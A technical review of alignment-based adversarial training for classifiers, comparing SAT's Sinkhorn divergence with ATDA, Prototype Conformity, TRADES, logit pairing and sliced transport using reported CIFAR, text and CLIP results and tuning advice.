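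On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the full method raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1% when the training attack took one step, and from 53.0% to 60.2% when the training attack was PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the method to PGD training lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 75.5%. Alignment can therefore improve the accuracy of PGD training, but not reliably.

### Separating the classes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute adversarial examples mainly to classes that lie too close together in the network's feature space. Their Prototype Conformity loss gives each class a trainable centre, or prototype. For an image with features f and class y it is

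$$\|f - w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\Big(\|f - w_j\|_2 + \|w_y - w_j\|_2\Big)$$

where w<sub>y</sub> is the centre of the image's own class and the w<sub>j</sub> are the other centres. The first part pulls the image towards its own centre. The sum pushes it away from the other centres and pushes the centres away from each other.

Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several depths, through small side branches that reduce the features' dimension. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD was 13.6% with the loss at only the last layer and 27.2% with it at the last three places they tested. With PGD training added, accuracy reached 46.7% at ε = 0.03, or about 7.7 brightness levels. Bouniot and colleagues later tested the public weights with ten-step PGD at ε = 8 levels and measured 32.3%. The slightly larger ε seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

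### The case against both methods

Bouniot and colleagues object that ATDA and Prototype Conformity align the representations only partially. ATDA matches means and covariances, which don't determine a distribution, as the four-image example shows. Prototype Conformity pulls images towards class centres and ignores the distribution's overall shape. This criticism is correct, although Mustafa and colleagues were trying to separate classes, not to match distributions.

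The second objection is that matching moments makes training unstable, with gradients that vanish or explode near the extreme points of a distribution. Bouniot and colleagues cite *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018), which shows that when a whole distribution shifts, the Wasserstein distance equals the distance it moved, while a kernel MMD gives a distorted value and can have vanishing gradients at the edges of the distributions.

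That result applies poorly to ATDA, whose mean term has no kernel. The term's gradient pushes every attacked image equally hard, regardless of its position, until the means agree. The covariance term is more open to the criticism, since its gradient grows with an image's distance from the mean. Song and colleagues report a training collapse on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but plain PGD training collapsed there too. SAT is also partly open to the criticism made in its own paper, because with very heavy smoothing its alignment term becomes the squared distance between the two means.

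### One training step

SAT replaces the moment-matching terms with the Sinkhorn divergence S<sub>σ</sub>. One step of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 labelled images.
2. Run seven steps of L∞ PGD against the current network to get an attacked copy of each image.
3. Pass both batches through the network and keep the two sets of representations.
4. Compute the cross-entropy of the attacked batch against the true labels.
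5. Run the Sinkhorn algorithm for 50 iterations between the two sets and within each set, and combine the three costs into the divergence.
6. Add the results of steps 4 and 5, and update the network's parameters by backpropagation.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\hat D, Y) + S_\sigma\big(f(D), f(\hat D)\big)$$

where D is the clean batch, D̂ the attacked batch, Y the labels and f(·) the set of representations. The transport cost is the squared Euclidean distance. The cost table for 128 images against 128 has only 16,384 entries, so most of the extra computation relative to ordinary training should come from the seven attack steps, which plain adversarial training needs as well.

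Clean images influence training only through the divergence, whereas ATDA also includes them in its cross-entropy term. The network can reduce the divergence by moving clean representations towards attacked ones or the other way round.

The divergence also has no weighting coefficient. Its influence depends on σ and on the scale of the representations, which changes during training. Anyone applying SAT to another network may therefore want to add one and tune it.

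PGD in step 2 searches for images that raise the classification loss, not the divergence that SAT adds as a penalty. The min-max structure of adversarial training therefore applies only to the first term of the loss.

### Which layer SAT aligns

The SAT paper does not specify which layer's representations SAT aligns. It uses the same symbol f for the model and its representations, and it describes the earlier work as bringing distributions closer "in the logit space", so SAT probably compares logits. The training command in Bouniot and colleagues' code repository sets the smoothing but has no option for a layer. Anyone reproducing the method should confirm the layer in the training script before comparing values of σ.

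If the representations are logits, they have 10 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100, and squared distance is a slightly odd way to compare them. Adding 1 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 image moves them by a squared distance of 10 but leaves every class probability unchanged. Training can also reduce the alignment term by shrinking all the logits, which doesn't make the network any harder to fool. Cross-entropy counteracts this shrinkage because it is lower when the correct logit is well above the others.

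The penalty may work better on other layers. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports that penalising hidden representations can preserve clean accuracy better than penalising logits. The paper's penalty compares each image with its own attacked copy, so the finding may not apply to SAT.

### Why two classes can trade places

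In their conference slides, Bouniot and colleagues say that SAT "fully aligns distributions" of clean and attacked representations. An attack can still succeed under full alignment because the divergence is computed from two sets of points, without labels or a record of which attacked image came from which clean one. In the earlier example, where clean features 0 and 2 became 1.9 and 0.1, the two images nearly swapped places, but the divergence was only 0.011.

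Suppose that the two images belong to different classes, A and B, and that the classifier gives class B the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>1−z</sup>) for a feature z, so the boundary between the classes is at z = 1. The table shows which losses penalise the exchange by comparing it with a harmless attack, which moves the feature at 0 to 0.1 and the feature at 2 to 1.9. For Prototype Conformity, the class centres are at 0 and 2.

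| Average loss per image | Harmless attack | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn divergence, σ = 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| ATDA, difference in means | 0 | 0 |
| ATDA, difference in variances | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Prototype Conformity | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| Squared distance to own clean image | 0.01 | 3.61 |

The first three losses are the same in both columns because both attacks produce the same set of features, {0.1, 1.9}. In SAT, only the cross-entropy term can differ between the two attacks.

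The alignment term can even push attacked images deeper into the wrong class. Suppose the attack has only just succeeded, with the class A image at 1.2 and the class B image at 0.8. The shortest moves that align these with the clean features take 1.2 up to 2 and 0.8 down to 0. At σ = 1, the gradient of the divergence pushes the class A image up with a strength of 0.36, while cross-entropy pushes it down with a strength of 0.27. The network's parameters link all images, so this toy calculation can't show how often the problem arises in practice. But cross-entropy may have to overcome a push in the wrong direction as well as penalise the exchange.

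The transport cost is higher when an attack moves images in only one direction between classes than when it swaps them. If the attack moves the class A image to 1.9 and leaves the class B image at 2, the plan has to move one of the attacked points back to 0, and the optimal plan has a transport cost of 1.8. When each class forms a tight cluster, the transport cost depends on the net flow between classes. If an attack moves five cat images into the dog cluster and three dog images into the cat cluster, the plan has to move only two images' worth of mass between the clusters. SAT's alignment term therefore works best against attacks that push many images towards the same few classes.

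Replacing transport with another measure of distribution distance does not remove this weakness. In *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020) train a discriminator to tell clean features from attacked ones, and train the classifier to produce features that the discriminator cannot tell apart. The discriminator cannot detect an attack that makes equal numbers of images from two classes swap places. Hou and colleagues recognised that their binary discriminator could not guarantee that attacked images of one class would stay together, so they added an output that predicts each attacked image's class. They report 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at about ε = 8, against 49.0% for their adversarially trained baseline, but fixed-step PGD has overstated the robustness of many defences.

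SAT and the version of ATDA that Bouniot and colleagues compared it with both get their label information from cross-entropy. They left out ATDA's margin loss because the original ablation had shown no significant improvement from it. That was reasonable, but it means they did not compare SAT with the complete ATDA method, which includes an alignment term that uses labels.

*SemRoDe* (2024) applies the alignment idea to text. It aligns the representations of ordinary sentences with those of sentences in which an attacker has replaced words, and a Sinkhorn distance is one of the measures it considers. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, but the transport calculation works the same way because it is done between vectors.

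### Penalties that compare each image with its own copy

A pairwise penalty uses the information that SAT discards. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced logit pairing, which adds λL(f(x), f(x̂)) to the adversarial training loss. Here x̂ is the attacked version of x, L measures the difference between their logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last row of the table is logit pairing with squared distance as L.

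TRADES compares probabilities instead. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into its error on clean images and a boundary error, which comes from correctly classified images that lie too close to the decision boundary. The training loss has a part for each, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it in essence as

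$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\hat x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where p<sub>θ</sub> is the vector of class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such vectors, and β is the weight of the second part. In the two-image example, the KL part is 0.001 for the harmless attack and 0.42 for the exchange. TRADES also generates its training attacks by running PGD on the KL part, so its attacker tries to maximise the same penalty that the trainer tries to minimise.

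The transport cost between two batches can never exceed the average pairwise cost, because pairing every image with its own copy is one of the plans that the minimisation considers:

$$W_2^2\big(f(D), f(\hat D)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|f(x_i) - f(\hat x_i)\|^2$$

Here n is the batch size. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) derives the corresponding bound for the Wasserstein distance of order 1. A small pairwise penalty therefore guarantees a small transport cost, but the transport cost can also be small when an individual image's clean and attacked representations are far apart.

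The two sides are equal if no attack moves a representation by more than half the distance from its clean position to the nearest other clean image in the batch. Each attacked image is then at least as close to its own original as to any other, so the optimal plan pairs it with that original. In this situation, SAT with little smoothing behaves almost like logit pairing. The methods differ when attacks move images past their neighbours.

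Sometimes the difference favours SAT. If an attacked image of a cat lands on the representation of another cat, the attack has done no harm. A transport plan can match the two without adding to the loss, while a pairwise penalty would still pull the attacked image back towards its original. If forcing every image back to its own position uses up capacity that the network needs for classification, a looser constraint could improve accuracy. Bouniot and colleagues don't test this explanation, because they compare SAT with ATDA, Prototype Conformity and several forms of adversarial training, but not with TRADES or logit pairing. Replacing the Sinkhorn term with the average squared distance between paired logits, and leaving everything else unchanged, would test it.

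Knowing which attacked image came from which clean one does not by itself make a defence strong. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* claimed the best defence yet against PGD, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6% under the targeted attack it was supposed to resist. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that two variants that need less computation, which pair or shrink the logits of clean images, only made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find. Pairing clean images with attacked ones could provide some real robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but much less than *Adversarial Logit Pairing* had claimed.

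Part of the effect of logit pairing may come from shrinking the logits rather than from matching pairs. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) shows that the penalty also regularises the logits. If all logits share a scale factor γ, the squared penalty contains γ², so smaller logits reduce it. SAT's squared-distance cost creates a similar incentive. A useful control is therefore a network trained with the same attack and a simple penalty on logit size. If it performs as well as SAT, transport is not responsible for the improvement.

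Penalties that keep clean and attacked representations close can also work against the classification loss. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization* traces part of the drop in clean accuracy to this "gradient conflict", and part to batch normalisation, which rescales features using the statistics of the current batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so statistics computed over a mixture fit neither well. The paper proposes stopping the penalty's gradient from flowing through one of the two branches, adding a small network that predicts one representation from the other, and keeping separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images. SAT's published loss includes none of these, but a builder could try the first and third without changing the transport calculation.

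### No bound on unseen attacks

SAT provides no certificate, meaning a proof that no perturbation within ε can change the answer for a given image. Its divergence is an average over a batch, so it can be small even when the defence fails completely on one image. If an attack moves one image's representation by a distance of 10 and leaves the other 127 where they were, the squared transport cost is at most 100/128, or about 0.78.

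Even a penalty on the single worst image in the batch would cover only the attacked images that PGD found. Mustafa and colleagues state that if no allowed perturbation can move an image's features by more than some distance r, a margin of more than 2r between images of different classes guarantees a safe decision. Neither SAT nor their own training procedure establishes such an r for any image.

Gai and colleagues also note that adversarial training generally gives robustness to the type of attack used in training. Alignment can extend that robustness somewhat. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, ATDA trained on one-step examples kept 68.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7.4% for ordinary training on the same kind of attack, but clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. The test attacks had the same norm and ε as the training attack, so the result gives little evidence about robustness to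 L2 perturbations, rotations or larger values of ε.

### What a batch of 128 can represent

SAT is meant to align two distributions but uses only 128 points from each at a time. Estimates of transport distances from samples can be very poor in high dimensions. According to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018), the error in estimating the plain optimal transport distance shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−1/d</sup> for n samples in d dimensions. With ten logits, halving the error would take about a thousand (2<sup>10</sup>) times as many images. For Sinkhorn divergences the rate is n<sup>−1/2</sup>, so four times as many images would be enough.

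However, the faster rate has a constant in front of it that depends on σ. *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) gives a bound proportional to

$$\big(1 + \lambda^{-d'/2}\big)\, n^{-1/2}$$

for points within a region of diameter 1, where λ is the smoothing at that scale and d′ is d rounded down to an even number. If the logits spread over a diameter of 10, squared distances shrink by a factor of 100 when they are rescaled, so σ = 1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.01. In ten dimensions the constant is then about 10<sup>10</sup>, and the bound is useless for a batch of 128. The true error may be far smaller, particularly if the logits gather in a few clusters, but the theory offers no assurance at these settings.

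These results assume that the two samples are independent, but in SAT they are not. Two independent batches of clean images would have a positive divergence even though they come from the same distribution. SAT compares a batch with attacked copies of the same images, so if the attack changes nothing, the two sets are identical and the divergence is zero. Much of the sampling noise should therefore cancel for weak attacks. Although the divergence ignores which clean image each attacked image came from, SAT still benefits from building both batches from the same images.

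Fatras, Zine and colleagues (2021), in *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications*, study what happens when training averages transport costs over many small batches. The average has unbiased estimates and gradients, so stochastic gradient descent can minimise it. But it differs from the transport cost between the full distributions. It also isn't a true distance, because for independently drawn batches it stays positive even between a distribution and itself.

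Batch size is therefore part of SAT's definition. With a batch of one, the only possible plan pairs the image with its own attacked copy, and the Sinkhorn divergence is exactly the squared-distance version of logit pairing. In a larger batch, each attacked image can be matched with more clean images, some of which may be closer to it than its own original. For exact transport, merging smaller batches can only lower the average squared distance between matched representations or leave it the same, because the smaller batches' plans combine into a valid plan for the larger one. Increasing the batch size to speed up training also loosens the constraint.

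The number of classes also matters. In a batch of 128, an attacked CIFAR-10 image has on average about 13 other clean images of its own class to match with. An attacked CIFAR-100 image has only about 1.3, so almost any match other than its own original belongs to the wrong class. Restricting the transport plan to matches within a class would stop SAT from rewarding exchanges between classes. On CIFAR-10 this would still leave some freedom within each class, but on CIFAR-100 it would make SAT close to a pairwise penalty unless the batches were much larger or contained several images from each of fewer classes.

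## Choosing the settings, and the accuracy the alignment method reached

Anyone training with SAT has to choose six settings: the batch size, the entropy parameter σ, the training ε, the number of attack steps, the number of Sinkhorn iterations and the number of epochs. Bouniot and colleagues varied σ and, for some of their tests, the training ε. They kept the batch at 128 images, the training attack at seven steps and the Sinkhorn algorithm at 50 iterations. Those three values are a reasonable starting point, but the experiments did not test whether others would work better.

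### The entropy parameter

The right value of σ depends on the scale of the representations, because σ has the unit of squared distance. If they all grow by a factor c, the divergence becomes

$$S_\sigma(c\mu, c\nu) = c^2\, S_{\sigma/c^2}(\mu, \nu)$$

As the features grow, the alignment term therefore gets stronger and its smoothing gets weaker. Logits tend to spread out as a network becomes more confident. If their spread increases tenfold during training, σ = 1 smooths as little at the end as σ = 0.01 would have at the start.

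Bouniot and colleagues tested five values of σ on a small network (ResNet20) for CIFAR-10 and on a much larger one (WideResNet-28-10) for CIFAR-100. Each score is an AUAC, the average accuracy under ten-step PGD as ε increases from 0 to a limit.

| σ | CIFAR-10, to ε = 16 | CIFAR-10, to ε = 30 | CIFAR-100, to ε = 16 | CIFAR-100, to ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.44% | 25.32% | 4.16% | 3.48% |
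| 0.1 | 39.94% | 28.16% | 5.18% | 4.59% |
| 1 | 44.26% | 29.69% | 29.69% | 19.83% |
| 10 | 44.69% | 28.09% | 28.55% | 18.08% |
| 100 | 44.38% | 27.11% | 27.59% | 17.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the three larger values of σ give scores within half a point of each other up to ε = 16. On CIFAR-100, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 cut the score from 29.69% to 5.18%. The accuracy curve behind the lower score must be nearly flat, because the scores at the two ε limits imply an average accuracy of about 3.9% between ε = 16 and ε = 30. The network had apparently learned very little about the images.

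Bouniot and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Fifty iterations may be too few, since the Sinkhorn algorithm converges more slowly as σ shrinks. Another possible cause is rounding, because in 32-bit arithmetic exp(−C/σ) becomes zero once C/σ exceeds about 104. At σ = 0.1 this happens for any two representations more than about 3.2 apart, a modest distance for vectors of 100 logits. Implementations that work with logarithms, like the algorithm in *SemRoDe*, avoid this rounding but still converge slowly when σ is small.

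The longer logit vectors on CIFAR-100 don't seem to explain the collapse on their own. If individual logits have the same spread on both datasets, squared distances are ten times as large with 100 logits as with 10. That would make σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-100 comparable to σ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, where the small network still scored 36.4%. Rerunning the failed setting with, say, 500 iterations would show whether convergence was the problem.

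A builder can reduce the dependence on scale by setting σ to a fixed fraction of the median squared distance between different clean images in the batch. Backpropagation should treat that median as a constant, or the network could lower the loss by changing σ. The builder can instead scale every representation to length 1. Squared distances then can't exceed 4, so σ = 1 smooths heavily and the builder has to retune σ.

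The best setting also depends on the threat model. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy curves for σ = 1 and σ = 100 cross at about ε = 5. Against an attacker limited to smaller changes than that, the heavier smoothing gave higher accuracy, even though its AUAC is lower.

### Training ε, attack steps and iterations

Bouniot and colleagues trained their large networks at ε = 4 and ε = 8 and compared them under the trust-region attack. With the larger training ε, SAT's AUAC, measured up to ε = 16, rose from 54.8% to 56.3% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 29.7% to 27.8% on CIFAR-100. A larger training ε helps against large perturbations but reduces accuracy on clean images, and a network can hardly be more accurate under attack than on clean images. A builder with a fixed threat model should start by training at the ε it specifies and try a smaller value if clean accuracy is poor.

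The number of attack steps largely determines the training time. Le, Tariq and Woo (2023), in *Bridging Optimal Transport and Jacobian Regularization by Optimal Trajectory*, timed several methods with ten-step attacks on CIFAR-100, using one graphics card. Ordinary training took 1.6 minutes per epoch, PGD training 12.3 and SAT 14.7. The Sinkhorn term and the extra pass over the clean images added about a fifth to the time of PGD training. Using fewer attack steps would save more time than using fewer Sinkhorn iterations, but a weaker training attack may leave the network less robust.

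The builder can easily check during training whether 50 iterations are enough by looking at the plan's row sums. The algorithm ends each round by correcting the columns, so any remaining error is in the rows. If the row sums differ noticeably from 1/128, the plan has not converged, and the builder should add iterations or raise σ.

### Epochs

The example command in Bouniot and colleagues' code repository trains ResNet20 for 60 epochs with σ = 1. In the paper, they trained that network for 60 epochs with every method, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after epochs 20 and 40. On WideResNet-28-10, SAT needed 400 epochs to converge, while the other methods converged within 200.

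Slow convergence can add more training time than the transport calculation. At the speeds Le and colleagues measured, 400 epochs of SAT take about 98 hours, and 100 epochs of PGD training take about 21. Their SAT runs on CIFAR-100 struggled to converge in 100 epochs, so they used 400 there too. They warn that the extra epochs could account for part of SAT's improvement. The control model without the Sinkhorn term should therefore get the same schedule. Overfitting can reduce the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks late in training, so both models also need held-out images for choosing the best epoch.

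### What the original comparison found

Bouniot and colleagues compared SAT at σ = 1 with ordinary training, PGD training, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, ATDA without its margin loss, and Prototype Conformity. They retrained every method on the same network except Prototype Conformity, for which they used public weights from a different network, trained with ε varying between 3 and 13.

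On CIFAR-10 with the large network, under ten-step PGD at ε = 8, SAT classified 49.31% of the test images correctly. Mixed training reached 46.46%, PGD training 46.26%, ATDA 42.1% and Prototype Conformity 32.32%. On CIFAR-100, with ε = 4 for both training and testing, SAT reached 42.09%, ATDA 40.64% and PGD training 39.91%, but SAT was less accurate than the others on clean images. The next table gives the AUAC up to ε = 16 for networks trained at ε = 8.

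| Dataset and network | Attack | PGD training | ATDA | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | PGD | 44.18% | 35.58% | 44.26% |
| CIFAR-10, large | PGD | 49.37% | 46.19% | 51.93% |
| CIFAR-100, large | PGD | 27.27% | 28.59% | 29.69% |
| CIFAR-10, large | Trust region | 52.05% | 50.94% | 56.29% |
| CIFAR-100, large | Trust region | 27.25% | 30.15% | 27.80% |

With the small network, where both methods trained for 60 epochs, SAT and PGD training perform almost equally well. SAT leads by 29.69% to 26.53% when the perturbation limit is 30, but the whole difference comes from perturbations above 16, which Bouniot and colleagues consider outside the scope of adversarial examples. In that range, SAT averages about 13.0% and PGD training about 6.4%.

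SAT's lead of 2.6 points with the large network is more useful, but network size and training time changed together, because SAT trained that network for twice as many epochs as its rivals did. A larger network may have the capacity to benefit from alignment, or the longer schedule may have helped. Running PGD training for 400 epochs could have separated the two explanations.

On CIFAR-100, SAT's lead over ATDA also depends on σ. SAT's AUAC under PGD is 29.69% at σ = 1 but 28.55% at σ = 10, just below ATDA's 28.59%. Bouniot and colleagues seem to have picked σ using the same test images as the final comparison, which would favour SAT slightly.

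The trust-region attack was weaker than ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, where it left every defended network with a higher AUAC, so those results add little support for SAT. It looks like a much harder test than PGD, and if it worked well it should leave no more accuracy at any ε. On CIFAR-100, changing the attack from PGD to trust region lowered SAT's score by 1.9 points and raised ATDA's by 1.6, so SAT fell behind ATDA. Some of SAT's apparent advantage on that dataset was therefore specific to PGD.

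Bouniot and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020. Their scores are best read as showing how well SAT did against the attacks of its time.

### SAT under AutoAttack

Le and colleagues later retrained SAT as a baseline for their own method and ran AutoAttack at ε = 8. They used WideResNet-34-10 with ten-step training attacks and trained for 100 epochs, except for SAT on CIFAR-100, which they trained for 400. They repeated each experiment three times and reported results from the last epoch.

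| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.54% | 45.77% | 59.77% | 23.28% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 86.63% | 46.28% | 60.61% | 24.57% |
| TRADES | 84.71% | 52.06% | 57.46% | 27.15% |
| SAT | 83.19% | 50.73% | 53.61% | 24.32% |
| Sliced transport | 84.26% | 51.97% | 57.69% | 24.35% |
| Sliced transport with Jacobian term | 84.01% | 52.57% | 58.20% | 28.36% |

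On CIFAR-10, SAT was still 5.0 points more accurate than PGD training under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Its robust accuracy fell from 53.5% under 20-step PGD to 50.7% under AutoAttack, a drop similar to TRADES's, so there is no sign of serious gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, SAT gained only 1.0 point over PGD training and lost 6.2 points of clean accuracy.

TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than SAT on both datasets. TRADES compares each image with its own attacked copy, while SAT can also match attacked images with other clean ones, which does not seem to have helped it overall. An epoch of TRADES took 16.4 minutes, 12% longer than one of SAT, but on CIFAR-100 TRADES needed a quarter as many epochs.

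The comparison with logit pairing is less clear. SAT was 4.5 points more robust on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the two were nearly equally robust and logit pairing was 7 points more accurate on clean images. The methods also differ in how they weight their losses and measure distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transport.

Le and colleagues' figures for the two standard baselines look sound, although the team had a rival method to promote and a last-epoch score can be unfair to methods that overfit. With the same network on CIFAR-10, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* gives 46.3% for PGD training and 51.8% for TRADES under AutoAttack.

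### Replacing the Sinkhorn divergence with sorted projections

Le and colleagues blame SAT's slow convergence on entropic smoothing, which they argue makes it unclear where each representation should move when there are many dimensions. Their method uses the sliced Wasserstein distance instead:

1. Draw a random direction and project the clean and attacked logits onto it, so that each image becomes a single number.
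2. Sort both sets of numbers and match them in order, which is the optimal plan on a line.
3. Repeat for K directions and add up the costs.

The method has no σ, but K and the weight of the transport term take its place. The matches also give every attacked representation an average direction of movement, v<sub>i</sub>. The second part of the loss uses this direction to make the network less sensitive:

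$$\Big\| \frac{\partial (v_i \cdot z_i)}{\partial x_i} \Big\|^2$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the clean image and z<sub>i</sub> is its vector of logits. The derivative, part of the network's Jacobian matrix, measures how strongly a small change in the pixels moves the logits along v<sub>i</sub>.

On CIFAR-10, transport alone accounted for most of the improvement over PGD training, and the Jacobian term added 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100, sliced transport alone reached about the same robust accuracy as SAT in a quarter of the epochs, with better clean accuracy. The Jacobian term then added 4.0 points, so most of the method's success on that dataset comes from limiting the model's sensitivity to input changes. Sorting ignores which attacked image came from which clean one, so images from different classes can still be swapped.

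On CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time moved the full method's AutoAttack score between 51.8% and 53.0%, a range wider than its half-point lead over TRADES. Increasing the weight of the transport term from 32 to 72 raised robust accuracy from 52.2% to 53.0% but reduced clean accuracy from 85.5% to 83.2%. Adding a weight to SAT's divergence would probably involve a similar trade-off.

Le and colleagues also tried Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. SAT did not converge within 400 epochs. PGD training reached 8.98% accuracy under AutoAttack and their full method reached 8.91%, but the full method was about 4 points more accurate on clean images. The smoothing itself could explain SAT's failure, but so could a σ that doesn't suit the larger logit vectors. With 128 images and 200 classes, an attacked image also has, on average, fewer than one other clean image of its own class to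 match with.

### Transport against other distances in text

*SemRoDe* compares alignment measures directly, in a model that classifies text. Its main comparison uses BERT, a language model, on film reviews that are either positive or negative. An attack called TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms to create attacked versions of a tenth of the training reviews. Training then adds a distance between clean and attacked features to the cross-entropy on clean reviews:

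$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\text{clean}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}(\text{clean}, \text{attacked})$$

SAT applies cross-entropy to the attacked inputs. In *SemRoDe*, the attacked reviews affect training only through a distance that ignores labels, so nothing in the loss prevents attacked reviews of one class from being aligned with clean reviews of the other. The paper lists this lack of class information among its limitations.

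The table shows accuracy under four word-substitution attacks. Clean accuracy was between 85.4% and 86.0% in every row.

| Distance | PWWS | BERTAttack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| L2 distance | 14.6% | 26.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Covariances (CORAL) | 27.0% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Optimal transport | 37.4% | 35.6% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| MMD | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

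Optimal transport improved on the undefended model under all four attacks, but it was unstable and worked only for a narrow range of settings. MMD did better than transport under three attacks and tied with it under PWWS. Each score comes from a single run on 500 reviews, so differences of two or three points mean little, but MMD's 15-point lead under TextBugger is too large to be due to chance.

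The proposed explanation is that transport works less well when training computes it on small batches, while MMD matches simpler statistics. (The paper mentions a kernel, but the MMD formula in its appendix compares only the two means.) *SemRoDe*'s sampling probably made this worse. It draws attacked reviews from a fixed set, so the clean and attacked batches may contain different texts. Part of the transport distance then measures the difference between unrelated reviews. In SAT, both batches come from the same images, so much of that noise cancels. The mismatch between *SemRoDe*'s batches also means that the poor L2 result isn't good evidence against penalties that compare each input with its own attacked copy.

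Alignment led to higher accuracy than training with labels on the same kind of attacked data. Under TextFooler, the model aligned with MMD reached 39.0% accuracy, compared with 18.4% for a model trained with an added cross-entropy term for the attacked reviews and no alignment. However, only the MMD model had its first 11 layers frozen, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

The strength λ had a broad optimum, with accuracy under TextFooler of about 39% at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and about 32% at λ = 0.1 and λ = 10. In an adaptive test, the attacker replaced the search method used to create the training examples with a plain greedy search. The aligned model's accuracy fell to 27.4%, while that of a model given ordinary adversarial training on the same data fell to 12.6%.

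### Later alignment methods

Later work on images has mostly compared each image with its own attacked copy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization* starts with a symmetrical penalty of this kind on hidden features, then tests remedies for gradient conflict and mixed normalisation statistics, separately and together. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the penalty alone gave 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.5% under AutoAttack. Stopping the gradient through the clean branch lowered both slightly, to 82.5% and 45.2%. Using separate normalisation instead raised them to 84.4% and 48.0%, and the two changes together gave 85.5% and 49.3%.

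Stopping the gradient helps because the penalty, which is meant to move attacked features towards clean ones, would otherwise also move clean features towards attacked ones. That can make the classes harder to tell apart. With the symmetrical penalty, the alignment and classification gradients opposed each other on more than 40% of the network's parameters. A builder can also stop the gradient through SAT's clean representations, but should then add a cross-entropy term for clean images, because SAT's published loss trains on them only through the divergence.

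Close alignment did not guarantee robustness. The symmetrical penalty produced clean and attacked features with an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of any method compared, but TRADES was more robust, with 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A low Sinkhorn divergence is therefore a poor criterion for choosing between SAT models.

The full method, AR-AT, also aligns several late layers and adds a small predictor network. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, it reached 90.9% clean accuracy and 50.8% under AutoAttack, against 84.3% and 51.8% for TRADES. Averaging the weights over training brought AR-AT to 90.1% and 54.0%, but the TRADES baseline did not get this extra step, so AR-AT's main advantage is its clean accuracy.

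Using separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images adds a risk, because a builder who deploys the network with the clean-image statistics would see excellent clean accuracy but have almost no defence. With the attacked-image statistics, AR-AT's ResNet-18 reached 87.9% accuracy on clean images and 52.1% under 20-step PGD. With the clean-image statistics, it reached 92.8% and 2.0%. Separate normalisation also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which generally use a different kind of normalisation.

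More recent methods align attacked images with text using CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a common space and classifies an image by finding the closest class description. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) uses optimal transport to match attacked image features with several generated descriptions of each class. *AGFT* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images without transport, using the original model's predicted probabilities as targets, to make it robust on datasets outside the training data. Both have an advantage over SAT, which uses an unlabelled clean batch, because each description belongs to a particular class.

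### Failures, symptoms and remedies

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| σ is too small for the feature scale | Clean accuracy stays near chance, or row sums of the plan are wrong after 50 iterations | Raise σ, add iterations and compute with logarithms |
| σ is too large | The plan is almost uniform, and the divergence reacts only to differences in the means | Lower σ |
| The feature scale drifts during training | The ratio of σ to the median squared distance changes from epoch to epoch | Tie σ to that median or normalise the features |
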